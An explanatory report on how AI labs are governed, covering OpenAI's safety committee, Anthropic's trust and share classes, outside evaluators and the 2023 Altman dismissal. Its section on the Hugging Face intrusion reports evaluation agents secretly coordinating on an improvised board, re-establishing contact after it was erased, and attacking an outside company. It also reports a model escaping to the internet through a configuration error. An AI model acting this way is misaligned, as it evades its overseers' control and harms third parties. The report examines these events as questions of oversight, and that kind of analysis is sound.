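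OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by the start of December. It has kept using the Critical rating in the meantime. On 5 November it gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model rated Critical that can find weaknesses in software and write attacks that use them, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, and Mozilla has begun to fix them. Defenders need to find such flaws before attackers do, which is a fair argument for release, but the argument would be easier to weigh if OpenAI had first published the rules for Critical models.

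Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed moving the thresholds from company frameworks into standards shared by all developers. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time its models were about to cross a capability limit. Altman and Brockman have not specified who would enforce the limits, InfoCom reports. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI published its own scores, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning.

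### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee got its present powers from a bargain with two states. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the plan because they supervise charities. In October 2025 both agreed not to object, on conditions. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the committee several powers:

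- It oversees and reviews safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models.
- It has "an effective approval right", under a contract between the nonprofit and the company, over the company's actions relating to safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even when the model is below the risk thresholds that would normally prevent release.

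This last power lets the committee stop a model that falls just short of a threshold if the members still think it too dangerous. OpenAI cannot remove the power by raising the thresholds in its framework, because the power does not depend on them. The nonprofit's board might be able to narrow the committee's authority, but it must notify California in advance of any material change. The state would then have time to object, but the notice requirement does not let it veto the change.

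The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information about AI safety as the company's directors. Zico Kolter, the first chair under the agreement, was still chair in September 2026. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments and calls the committee "a critical decision maker".

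All these powers favour caution. The committee can overrule executives to halt a release, but the agreement does not let it overrule them to order one. A minority that thinks OpenAI is too slow can use the committee only to vote against further delay.

### Directors who may consider only the mission

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must weigh stockholders' returns against other interests. But on "safety and security issues", OpenAI's corporate charter requires its directors and the members of its Safety and Security Committee to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the work that people do) benefits all of humanity.

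Suppose that delaying a model for three months would cost its developer $3 billion and reduce the risk of a serious cyberattack. Anthropic's directors would have to weigh the $3 billion along with everything else. OpenAI's directors, if the delay is a safety issue, would have to disregard the loss to stockholders and ask which choice is better for humanity.

A director could follow the rule and still vote for release, honestly arguing that the model would help doctors or software defenders. A director could also argue that the money serves the mission, because without the $3 billion OpenAI would fall behind a reckless rival or have less to spend on safety research. A court would find it hard to tell a sincere director from a greedy one, since both could give the same reason.

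Neither the rule nor the committee's approval right defines "safety and security". Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase, and that the contract containing the approval right is not public. Withholding a model because it can break into computers is surely a safety decision. It is less clear whether the same is true of decisions to spend less computing power on monitoring, to adopt a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder to follow, or to sign a contract with the Pentagon, since each could affect safety but is also an ordinary business decision.

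If OpenAI's executives classify a decision as a safety issue, the committee has an approval right and the directors may not consider profit. If they classify it as business, the committee might never see it and the directors can consider profit. The agreement does not specify who settles a disagreement about the classification. An objector inside OpenAI might therefore do better to argue that a decision is a safety issue before arguing that it is a bad one.

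### Two formal delays

The best public evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, the committee's requests for information or data before its final review had also delayed a model. He said the company had not pushed back.

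This is more than most oversight bodies can show. The delays suggest that the committee is more than a formality, since it has evidently read enough to ask for more. But Kolter spoke of requests that the company went along with, and nobody has yet seen what would happen if the chief executive refused one. He also didn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Two month-long delays over a dangerous capability would be much stronger evidence of control than two delays of a few days over missing paperwork.

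### The Hugging Face intrusion

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The decisions that might have prevented it were about tests inside the company, and none of them was a decision to release a model. Not For Private Gain assembled this sequence from OpenAI's own reports and from the press:

- **12 May:** Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin to exchange messages on an improvised internal board. A team notices some of this in May but does not grasp its significance.
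- **27 June:** Responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advise that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents' activity crashes an internal server. OpenAI repairs it, erasing the message board in the process.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes the evaluations. The agents soon find another way to communicate.
- **Mid-July:** About 700 of some 1,200 agents take part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasts a weekend and involves more than 17,000 separate actions. They steal credentials and copy private code.
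- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI has not yet realised that its own models were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI says publicly that they were.

OpenAI had systems that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Someone chose to continue without them on 27 June, and someone chose to restart on 7 July. The committee has authority to oversee both choices because they concerned safety practices in model development. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

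The incident does not prove that the committee was careless, because its members may have heard nothing until Hugging Face went public. They may also have heard early and agreed that the tests could continue, which would be a failure of judgement rather than a lack of information. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing what the committee knew and when.

Information probably matters more than judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee would stop nine out of ten dangerous actions it heard about, but hears about only one in five. It would stop 18% of all dangerous actions. Perfect judgement would raise this to 20%, while hearing about every dangerous action would raise it to 90%.

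*Not For Private Gain* doubts that the committee can get information on its own. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to give away money. At the time of the intrusion, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the committee's other members had duties to both. The nonprofit has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who sits only on its board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, counts two of the nonprofit's eleven directors who do not also sit on the company's board.

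The campaigners are not neutral, and the lack of public evidence about staff does not prove that there are none. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, gave their concern some support when he testified in May that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This reasonably describes who employs the researchers, but it fits poorly with an agreement that lets the nonprofit's committee overrule the company on safety.

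If the committee does lack staff, the nonprofit can get them from the company. The California memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the people, technology and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could ask for a dozen full-time engineers with access to OpenAI's incident records, and the company would have to provide them if the nonprofit's board judged the request reasonable. That would depend on the willingness of the board's directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board.

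OpenAI has responded to the incident mainly by changing its systems. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and says it monitors them in most settings, including all internal use with tools. These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, which would have helped on 27 June only if someone with access to it had wanted to stop.

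### Anthropic's committee and the White House accord

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too. Its members at the time of the stock market filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither is an Anthropic executive, which gives them some distance from the people whose decisions they review. They can stop a release by themselves only if the full board has delegated that power to them. Unlike OpenAI's committee, theirs belongs to the company's own board, which could take back any power it gave them. Like every Anthropic director, they also have to balance stockholders' returns against safety.

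In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that could make such committees standard. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor can tell the directors that a safeguard does not work, and can embarrass them if the finding becomes public, but cannot block a release unless a contract or a law gives it that power. A board could grant that power to its committee. A company could therefore honour the accord with a committee that can block releases or with one that only receives a presentation twice a year.

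### Evaluators inside the building

Anthropic also pledged that September to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

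The assessors have access to things outsiders rarely see, including source code, training data, unreleased models and conversations with researchers, but not to everything an employee can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is likely to discourage the employees who most need to speak privately.

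OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment, and that OpenAI expects the relationships to deepen. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but argues that the programme falls short of what Altman promised in September.

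Apollo cannot stop a release. Its influence depends on whether somebody with that power reads its report, believes it and acts before the model is released. The same applies to companies' annual reports on themselves. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* assesses its progress under five headings and ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The California memorandum requires OpenAI to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which made the first one due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by the start of December.

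| Body | Can it stop a release? | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes, unless the board objects | Order more testing |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | Recommend release, delay or safeguards |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Require safeguards, ask for information |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Only if the board has given it that power | Advise the board |
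| Board committee under the White House accord | Only if the company's board has given it that power | Advise the board |
| Outside auditor under the accord | No, unless a contract or law provides for it | Report on safety controls |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | Test models, publish findings |

A report can still change a release if it reaches people with the power to stop it. Suppose Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitors miss one in three attempts by a model to evade its safeguards. The Safety and Security Committee could halt the next release until the company fixed the monitors, even if the model were below every threshold in the Preparedness Framework. At Anthropic, an embedded evaluator with the same finding would have to persuade the chief executive or the board to do the same.

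## Outside bodies that choose the directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. Neither body runs the company it oversees. Someone who cannot persuade the current directors to delay or release a model can try to persuade the people who choose them.

### A trust without beneficiaries

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware law allows, whose trustees pursue a stated aim. Most trusts instead hold property for particular people, such as the donor's grandchildren, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's aim mirrors Anthropic's. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees must use their powers to combine the pursuit of profit with the company's mission and the interests of the people it affects. The trustees therefore have no mandate to pursue safety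 without regard to profit.

A trust without beneficiaries needs someone else who can go to court if the trustees ignore its purpose. The trust agreement gave that right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough, but not to the public. Those who can enforce the trust are therefore probably more likely to complain about an expensive delay than about a reckless release.

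The idea dates from 2021, when Anthropic's first investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to improve the legal design and look for trustees. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic named the five people its board had chosen after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
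- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became the trust's chair
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity

Since then the trustees have elected their own successors. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but do not need their consent. Each trustee serves a one-year term so that the others regularly reconsider the appointment.

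These rules leave a minority of trustees in a weak position. If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of them can elect directors over the objections of the other two, and can then decline to give those two another term. A dissenting trustee, whether they think the company is too reckless or too timid, may have only a few months to win over a colleague.

### From one director to a majority

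The trust acts through Class T stock, which only it holds. In 2023 Anthropic had five directors and planned for the trust to choose one of them, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. The trust was to have a majority within four years. Anthropic argued that a young company often works best with simple governance, and that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an experimental design. It also created a board seat for its newer investors.

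The trust gained its board majority in April 2026, about a year before the deadline, and now chooses the directors for four of the seven seats. One seat was vacant in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). If an empty seat is one of the trust's four, the trust has chosen only three of the six sitting directors, who cannot pass a motion alone when everyone attends. The trust can therefore lose its voting majority for as long as the trustees take to fill the seat.

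The trustees' right to advance notice of major actions may leave them little time to respond. Anthropic's charter from before the listing gave the trust five calendar days' notice before the company sold or transferred stock carrying at least half of the total voting power. In five days, the trustees could consult a lawyer or object in public, but they could replace directors only if they already had candidates ready. A sale of stock carrying 49% of the votes would not have triggered the clause.

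### What the trustees cannot do

The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They can only elect and remove directors, who can then dismiss him. Suppose that all five trustees conclude that Dario Amodei is releasing models too quickly:

1. The trustees ask the four Class T directors for their views. They cannot order them to act.
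2. If the directors defend Amodei, the trustees can remove some or all of them and elect others.
3. The new directors study the evidence and form their own opinion of Amodei.
4. If four of the seven directors then vote to dismiss him, he loses his job as chief executive.

Amodei might still stay on the board. The founders' special share gives them a majority of the votes for the three seats the trust does not fill, so they could keep him in one of them.

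The trustees also have no vote on a training run, a release or an amendment to the safety framework. According to Libnanews, the final prospectus limits the trust to appointing and advising, and leaves strategy to the board. A trustee who disagrees with a decision can argue with the directors or help replace them, but cannot block the decision in the meantime.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

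| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F | The founders' company | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
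| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four directors | No |

Lichtenberg partly compares Anthropic's arrangement to the one at the *New York Times*, where a trust for the Ochs-Sulzberger family controls the class of stock that elects most of the directors. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the family also owns part of the newspaper and benefits when it makes money.

Because the trust alone can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its usual rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL reported that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The trust was meant to make the board more independent, but its power has also allowed an executive to help select board candidates. The trustees still have the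 final say on their own four directors.

### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and included ways to change it. Morley and colleagues describe three in the original design:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
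- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Under those terms, the trustees and directors would no longer have been able to change the rules by themselves from April 2026. This makes sense, since the trustees would have chosen most of the directors by then. The stockholders' power to act alone was a "failsafe" in case the trustees behaved badly. The required supermajority was to rise over time, on the theory that Anthropic would learn from experience while its models became more dangerous.

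Anthropic did not include the percentages for the voting thresholds in its announcement. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, based on a copy of the company's charter later obtained from the State of Delaware, describes the thresholds as the charter's only moderately important news about the trust. The threshold reported before the listing was 85%.

Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's 2026 prospectus that the founders, voting with the employees, can overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from Class E shares, which carry no right to profits and are separate from any ordinary stock that employees own. Business Standard, citing *The Information*, wrote that Anthropic planned to use these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. If the founders wanted to reduce the trust's powers and the trustees refused, the employees could decide the matter.

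If Mowshowitz is right, the power to overrule the trustees has moved from investors to insiders. The original failsafe protected stockholders who feared that trustees would sacrifice their money, while the newer arrangement protects the founders and employees. These insiders may care more about the mission, but they also own valuable stock and work for the company the trust is supposed to check. The change would make it easier for the founders to get rid of a cautious trust and harder for outside investors to do so.

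Employees would gain some power to protect the trust as well as to overrule it, because the founders could not use this route without enough employees' support. Mowshowitz's summary does not give the share of employees needed. If 40% of employees objected, they could stop the founders under a two-thirds requirement but not under a simple majority. The company also decides whom to hire and dismiss, so over time its executives have some influence over who votes.

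### Counting the votes

The 85% threshold would be hard to reach without the founders. On general matters their Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes, and all the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%. The founders also own Class A shares themselves. The holdings listed in *Anthropic-IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. At the offer price of $83, a company worth about $1.1 trillion has roughly 13.3 billion shares outstanding, so the founders' holdings come to about 13% of the total. If they have the same proportion of the Class A votes, the count looks like this:

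| Voters | Share of all votes |
|---|---|
| Founders, through Class F | 50.1% |
| Founders, through their own Class A shares | About 6.4% |
| Everyone else with Class A shares | About 43.5% |

If the 85% threshold still applied and Class F votes counted towards it, the founders would start with about 56.5% of the votes. They would need another 28.5 percentage points, which means persuading the holders of about two thirds of the remaining Class A votes (28.5 divided by 43.5). Investors who wanted to save the trust could defeat the founders with just over 15% of all votes, or about 35% of the votes the founders don't hold.

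Suppose the investors want to abolish the trust because it keeps delaying profitable models, and the founders want to keep it. Even if every other holder of Class A stock votes for abolition, the proposal gets 43.5% and fails. The founders can therefore protect the trust from investors by themselves, but under an 85% rule they would need a good deal of outside help to overrule it. The route Mowshowitz describes would let them overrule it with the employees' help instead.

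These figures are rough, partly because the total includes Class N shares, which do not vote. Excluding them would somewhat raise the founders' percentage of the Class A vote.

### Is the trust powerless?

Critics argued for years that Anthropic's trust might be powerless. The company had not published the full terms, and stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust without its consent. Nor had the company shown that the trustees could do anything that stockholders strongly opposed. A review of the company's charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found nothing alarming and took this as a small point in Anthropic's favour, but said the earlier concerns "all still stand in some form".

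The trust's designers argue that any new institution needs a way to correct its mistakes. If the five trustees, who choose their own successors, had permanent power, nobody could remove them if they became incompetent or corrupt. A high threshold lets stockholders deal with a disaster without letting them interfere in every disagreement. Defenders of the trust also argue that its power matters even if stockholders can abolish it, because they would have to do so openly, and many would hesitate to be seen dismissing the trustees over a safety warning.

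The trust has also started to use its power, and its choices for the board include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan of Novartis. Both had successful careers before they joined and do not need the seat for money or reputation, which should make it easier for them to disagree with the founders. The trust has renewed its own membership as well. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had become a trustee.

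These appointments show that the trust is active, but they are weaker evidence that it will resist the founders. The trustees do not appear to have removed a director or elected one over the founders' public opposition. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The choice of Hastings and Narasimhan fits that view, since both know far more about running large companies than about testing dangerous models. But Narasimhan, as a drug company's chief executive, has relevant experience of trials and regulators, and directors can hire experts to explain the rest.

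The trust may become more important as the founders leave. Their Class F share can lapse if too few of them remain. The trust would then keep its four board seats, and ordinary stockholders would elect the other three. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. KSL reported that the board would also split into three groups of similar size, with members serving three-year terms, so that outside investors could not replace all of their directors at one meeting.

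Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to a holder who does not share the company's mission. KSL reported that the directors would still have to follow provisions about the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is weak on its own, because the law gives directors a lot of freedom to balance that purpose against profit.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has more power to appoint directors than Anthropic's trust. Through its Class N shares it appoints all of the company's directors, so a hostile investor cannot elect any. (OpenAI's Class N shares are unrelated to Anthropic's, which are mostly non-voting.) The Foundation also held about 26% of OpenAI when the company restructured in October 2025, so a delay that lowers OpenAI's value also reduces the money the Foundation can give away.

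The Foundation can remove the directors it appoints. Under Delaware's usual rule on directors elected by a single class, Microsoft or another investor could not remove one merely for being too cautious. Even if OpenAI's charter also let a large majority of other stockholders remove these directors, those stockholders could not choose the replacements. They could still make the job unattractive, because a director who upset investors would risk removal even if the Foundation objected.

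A bigger problem is that the two boards have mostly the same members. By OpenAI Report Card's count, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The first director to sit only on the nonprofit's board was Zico Kolter. OpenAI had until October 2026 to have a second, who is now Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees at Anthropic.

Suppose Kolter and Christiano want the Foundation to replace the company's directors for approving a dangerous release. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority and everyone attends, the two need four more votes, all of which would have to come from people who also sit on the company's board. Those four would be voting to remove their colleagues, and perhaps themselves, over a decision they may have supported.

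The overlap has a practical benefit, because directors who attend both sets of meetings know what the company is doing. Trustees at Anthropic depend more on what the company tells them. But the Foundation can hardly judge the company's board independently when most of its own directors sit on that board. OpenAI could reduce the problem by appointing more directors who, like Christiano, sit only on the nonprofit's board. If six of the eleven did, they could replace the company's directors without the votes of anyone who had taken part in the company board's decision.

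The legal scholar Jesse Fried worries instead that such bodies, which he calls guardians, can do too much harm. According to *Fortune* (2026), he argues in his paper that they have hurt investors and undermined the mission they were meant to protect. He thinks OpenAI's current guardians are no more constrained than the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he expects them to avoid anything drastic in the near term. *Fortune* noted that Altman selected the current board.

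Fried and the people who call Anthropic's trust powerless could both be right at different times. A body that usually defers to executives may do nothing about a series of small risks and then take a drastic step in a crisis, with little experience of using its power. Using that power regularly on smaller matters would help with both problems. If trustees had already replaced a director or two over ordinary disagreements, the company, its investors and the trustees themselves would have a better idea of what to expect.

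After OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reported that Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told them it could not. Unlike OpenAI's directors at the time, Anthropic's had to take stockholders' interests into account. That makes them less likely to suddenly damage the company's value, but they still could. Four directors can dismiss a chief executive, and since April 2026 four of the directors have been the trust's choices.

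### DeepMind asks Google for independence

The founders of DeepMind, a London laboratory, asked for an outside body after they had sold the company to Google in 2014. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy and a separate legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks. One idea was to use a legal form designed for nonprofit groups. The founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

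Google had good commercial reasons to refuse. It owned DeepMind, paid for its research, and would have given up control of technology its own products might depend on. DeepMind's founders had expertise and could threaten to leave, but they had no share class or contract that could make Google agree. Anthropic's founders were in a much better position when they designed their trust, because they still controlled their company and investors who disliked the trust could invest elsewhere.

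A separate structure would not necessarily have made DeepMind safer. A nonprofit laboratory might have struggled to pay for computing power, and could have depended on Google through a contract instead of through ownership. The timing probably matters more than the legal form, because founders can most easily give power to an outside body before they need the consent of someone who would lose by it.

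### Why appointment works slowly

Unless the charter forbids it, Delaware law generally lets stockholders act by signing a written consent instead of holding a meeting. The sole holder of a class of shares could then remove a director and elect another within a day. Finding a good replacement can take several months, because the candidate must be able to judge technical evidence, have time for the work, be free of serious conflicts of interest and be willing to join a board during a dispute.

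Appointing directors is too slow a process for many safety decisions. The attack on Hugging Face lasted a weekend, which was too short for trustees to stop it by finding a new director. Appointment is better suited to long-lasting decisions, such as the removal of Anthropic's pledge to pause. Trustees who disliked that change could spend six months finding directors who would restore the pledge, and the new directors could still affect every later release.

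Directors whom the trustees elect for their concern about safety still have a duty to act for the company and to balance stockholders' interests against its mission. If they voted as the trustees told them to, without looking at the evidence, a court might doubt that their decision was informed. The trustees can ask candidates about their general views, but they cannot safely demand a promise to block a particular model. OpenAI's appointees have more freedom on safety issues, where they must set aside stockholders' financial interests, but they too must reach their own conclusions.

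Directors can also change their minds after they join a board. They get to know the executives and hear in detail about rivals and unpaid bills. Some will become more relaxed about the risks, and others will see test results that frighten them, so the trustees who chose them may not get the votes they expected.

A narrow majority is unreliable if directors are even slightly independent of the trustees who elected them. If the trustees want a stricter safety framework and elect four of seven directors, each might have an 80% chance of voting for it. If the other three oppose it and everyone attends, all four must vote in favor. The chance of that is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, assuming they decide independently. If the trustees elected five of the seven, they could lose one vote and still win, and the chance would rise to about 74%. The figures would be the same if the trustees wanted a looser framework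 and the other directors wanted to keep the strict one.

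## What happens when a board dismisses the chief executive

A board can dismiss its chief executive without asking the stockholders. OpenAI's directors announced Sam Altman's dismissal on 17 November 2023. Most of the staff then threatened to leave, and OpenAI's largest investor offered them jobs. By 21 November the directors had agreed to take Altman back, though no court or stockholder vote had required them to. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

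### Four votes out of six

In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., governed all of OpenAI, including its for-profit business. The nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, its chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outside members held no equity in OpenAI, and the board did not answer to investors.

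OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove a colleague by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board had six members, so removal took four votes, and if Altman and Brockman opposed it, the other four all had to agree. Three other directors had resigned and the board had not replaced them. If it had, there would have been nine directors and removal would have taken five votes.

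Sutskever was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI. Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported from the same trial that he spent months gathering evidence against Altman.

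### From the vote to the return

The board voted on Thursday 16 November to dismiss Altman and make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Brockman was not at the meeting. By his account, which Fan and Nguyen cite, Murati was the only member of the management team who knew in advance.

OpenAI (2023) announced the decision on Friday. The board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports that three more people had left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

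By Saturday, people close to the talks were telling reporters that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back. Altman returned to the office on Sunday wearing a guest pass, but the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Murati went back to her old post.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

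The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman, and he formally returned on the 29th. OpenAI announced a new initial board of Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. The settlement was a partial victory for Altman and Brockman, who did not get their board seats back at first.

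### The staff letter and the share sale

Counts of the signatures differ, probably because people kept signing throughout Monday. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reports more than 500 of roughly 770 employees. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports more than 700, over 90% of the staff. Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 of 700. The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023).

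The signatories demanded that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman, appoint two new lead independent directors, and then resign in full. They suggested Taylor and Will Hurd, a former OpenAI director, for the new seats. Signing did not commit an employee to leave, because the letter said only that signatories "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone.

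Many employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The buyers had not yet paid, and Fortune (2023) judged the sale "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. It pointed out that employees would also lose a lot if they carried out their threat to follow him to Microsoft. Altman's return, which they were demanding, was therefore their best financial outcome.

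This gave the staff a motive, but it may not have been the main one for most of them. Some may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at the board or fear that the company would collapse. Nobody has published evidence that could separate these reasons.

### Candour and safety

In its statement, the board accused Altman of a lack of candour and did not mention a dangerous model. The day after his appointment, Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety". Even so, public explanations multiplied over the following days, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* observed, and many people assumed the directors had acted to slow the company down.

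The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, they found that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. They concluded that the old board's statement had accurately given its reasons. They also concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

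Outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached these conclusions, because OpenAI published only the summary, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. Taylor and Summers, who made up the committee that chose the firm, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. But the summary is not wholly favourable to Altman, and Taylor said the old board had acted in good faith.

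More evidence emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, which a jury rejected in May 2026. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman disputed these accounts and told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

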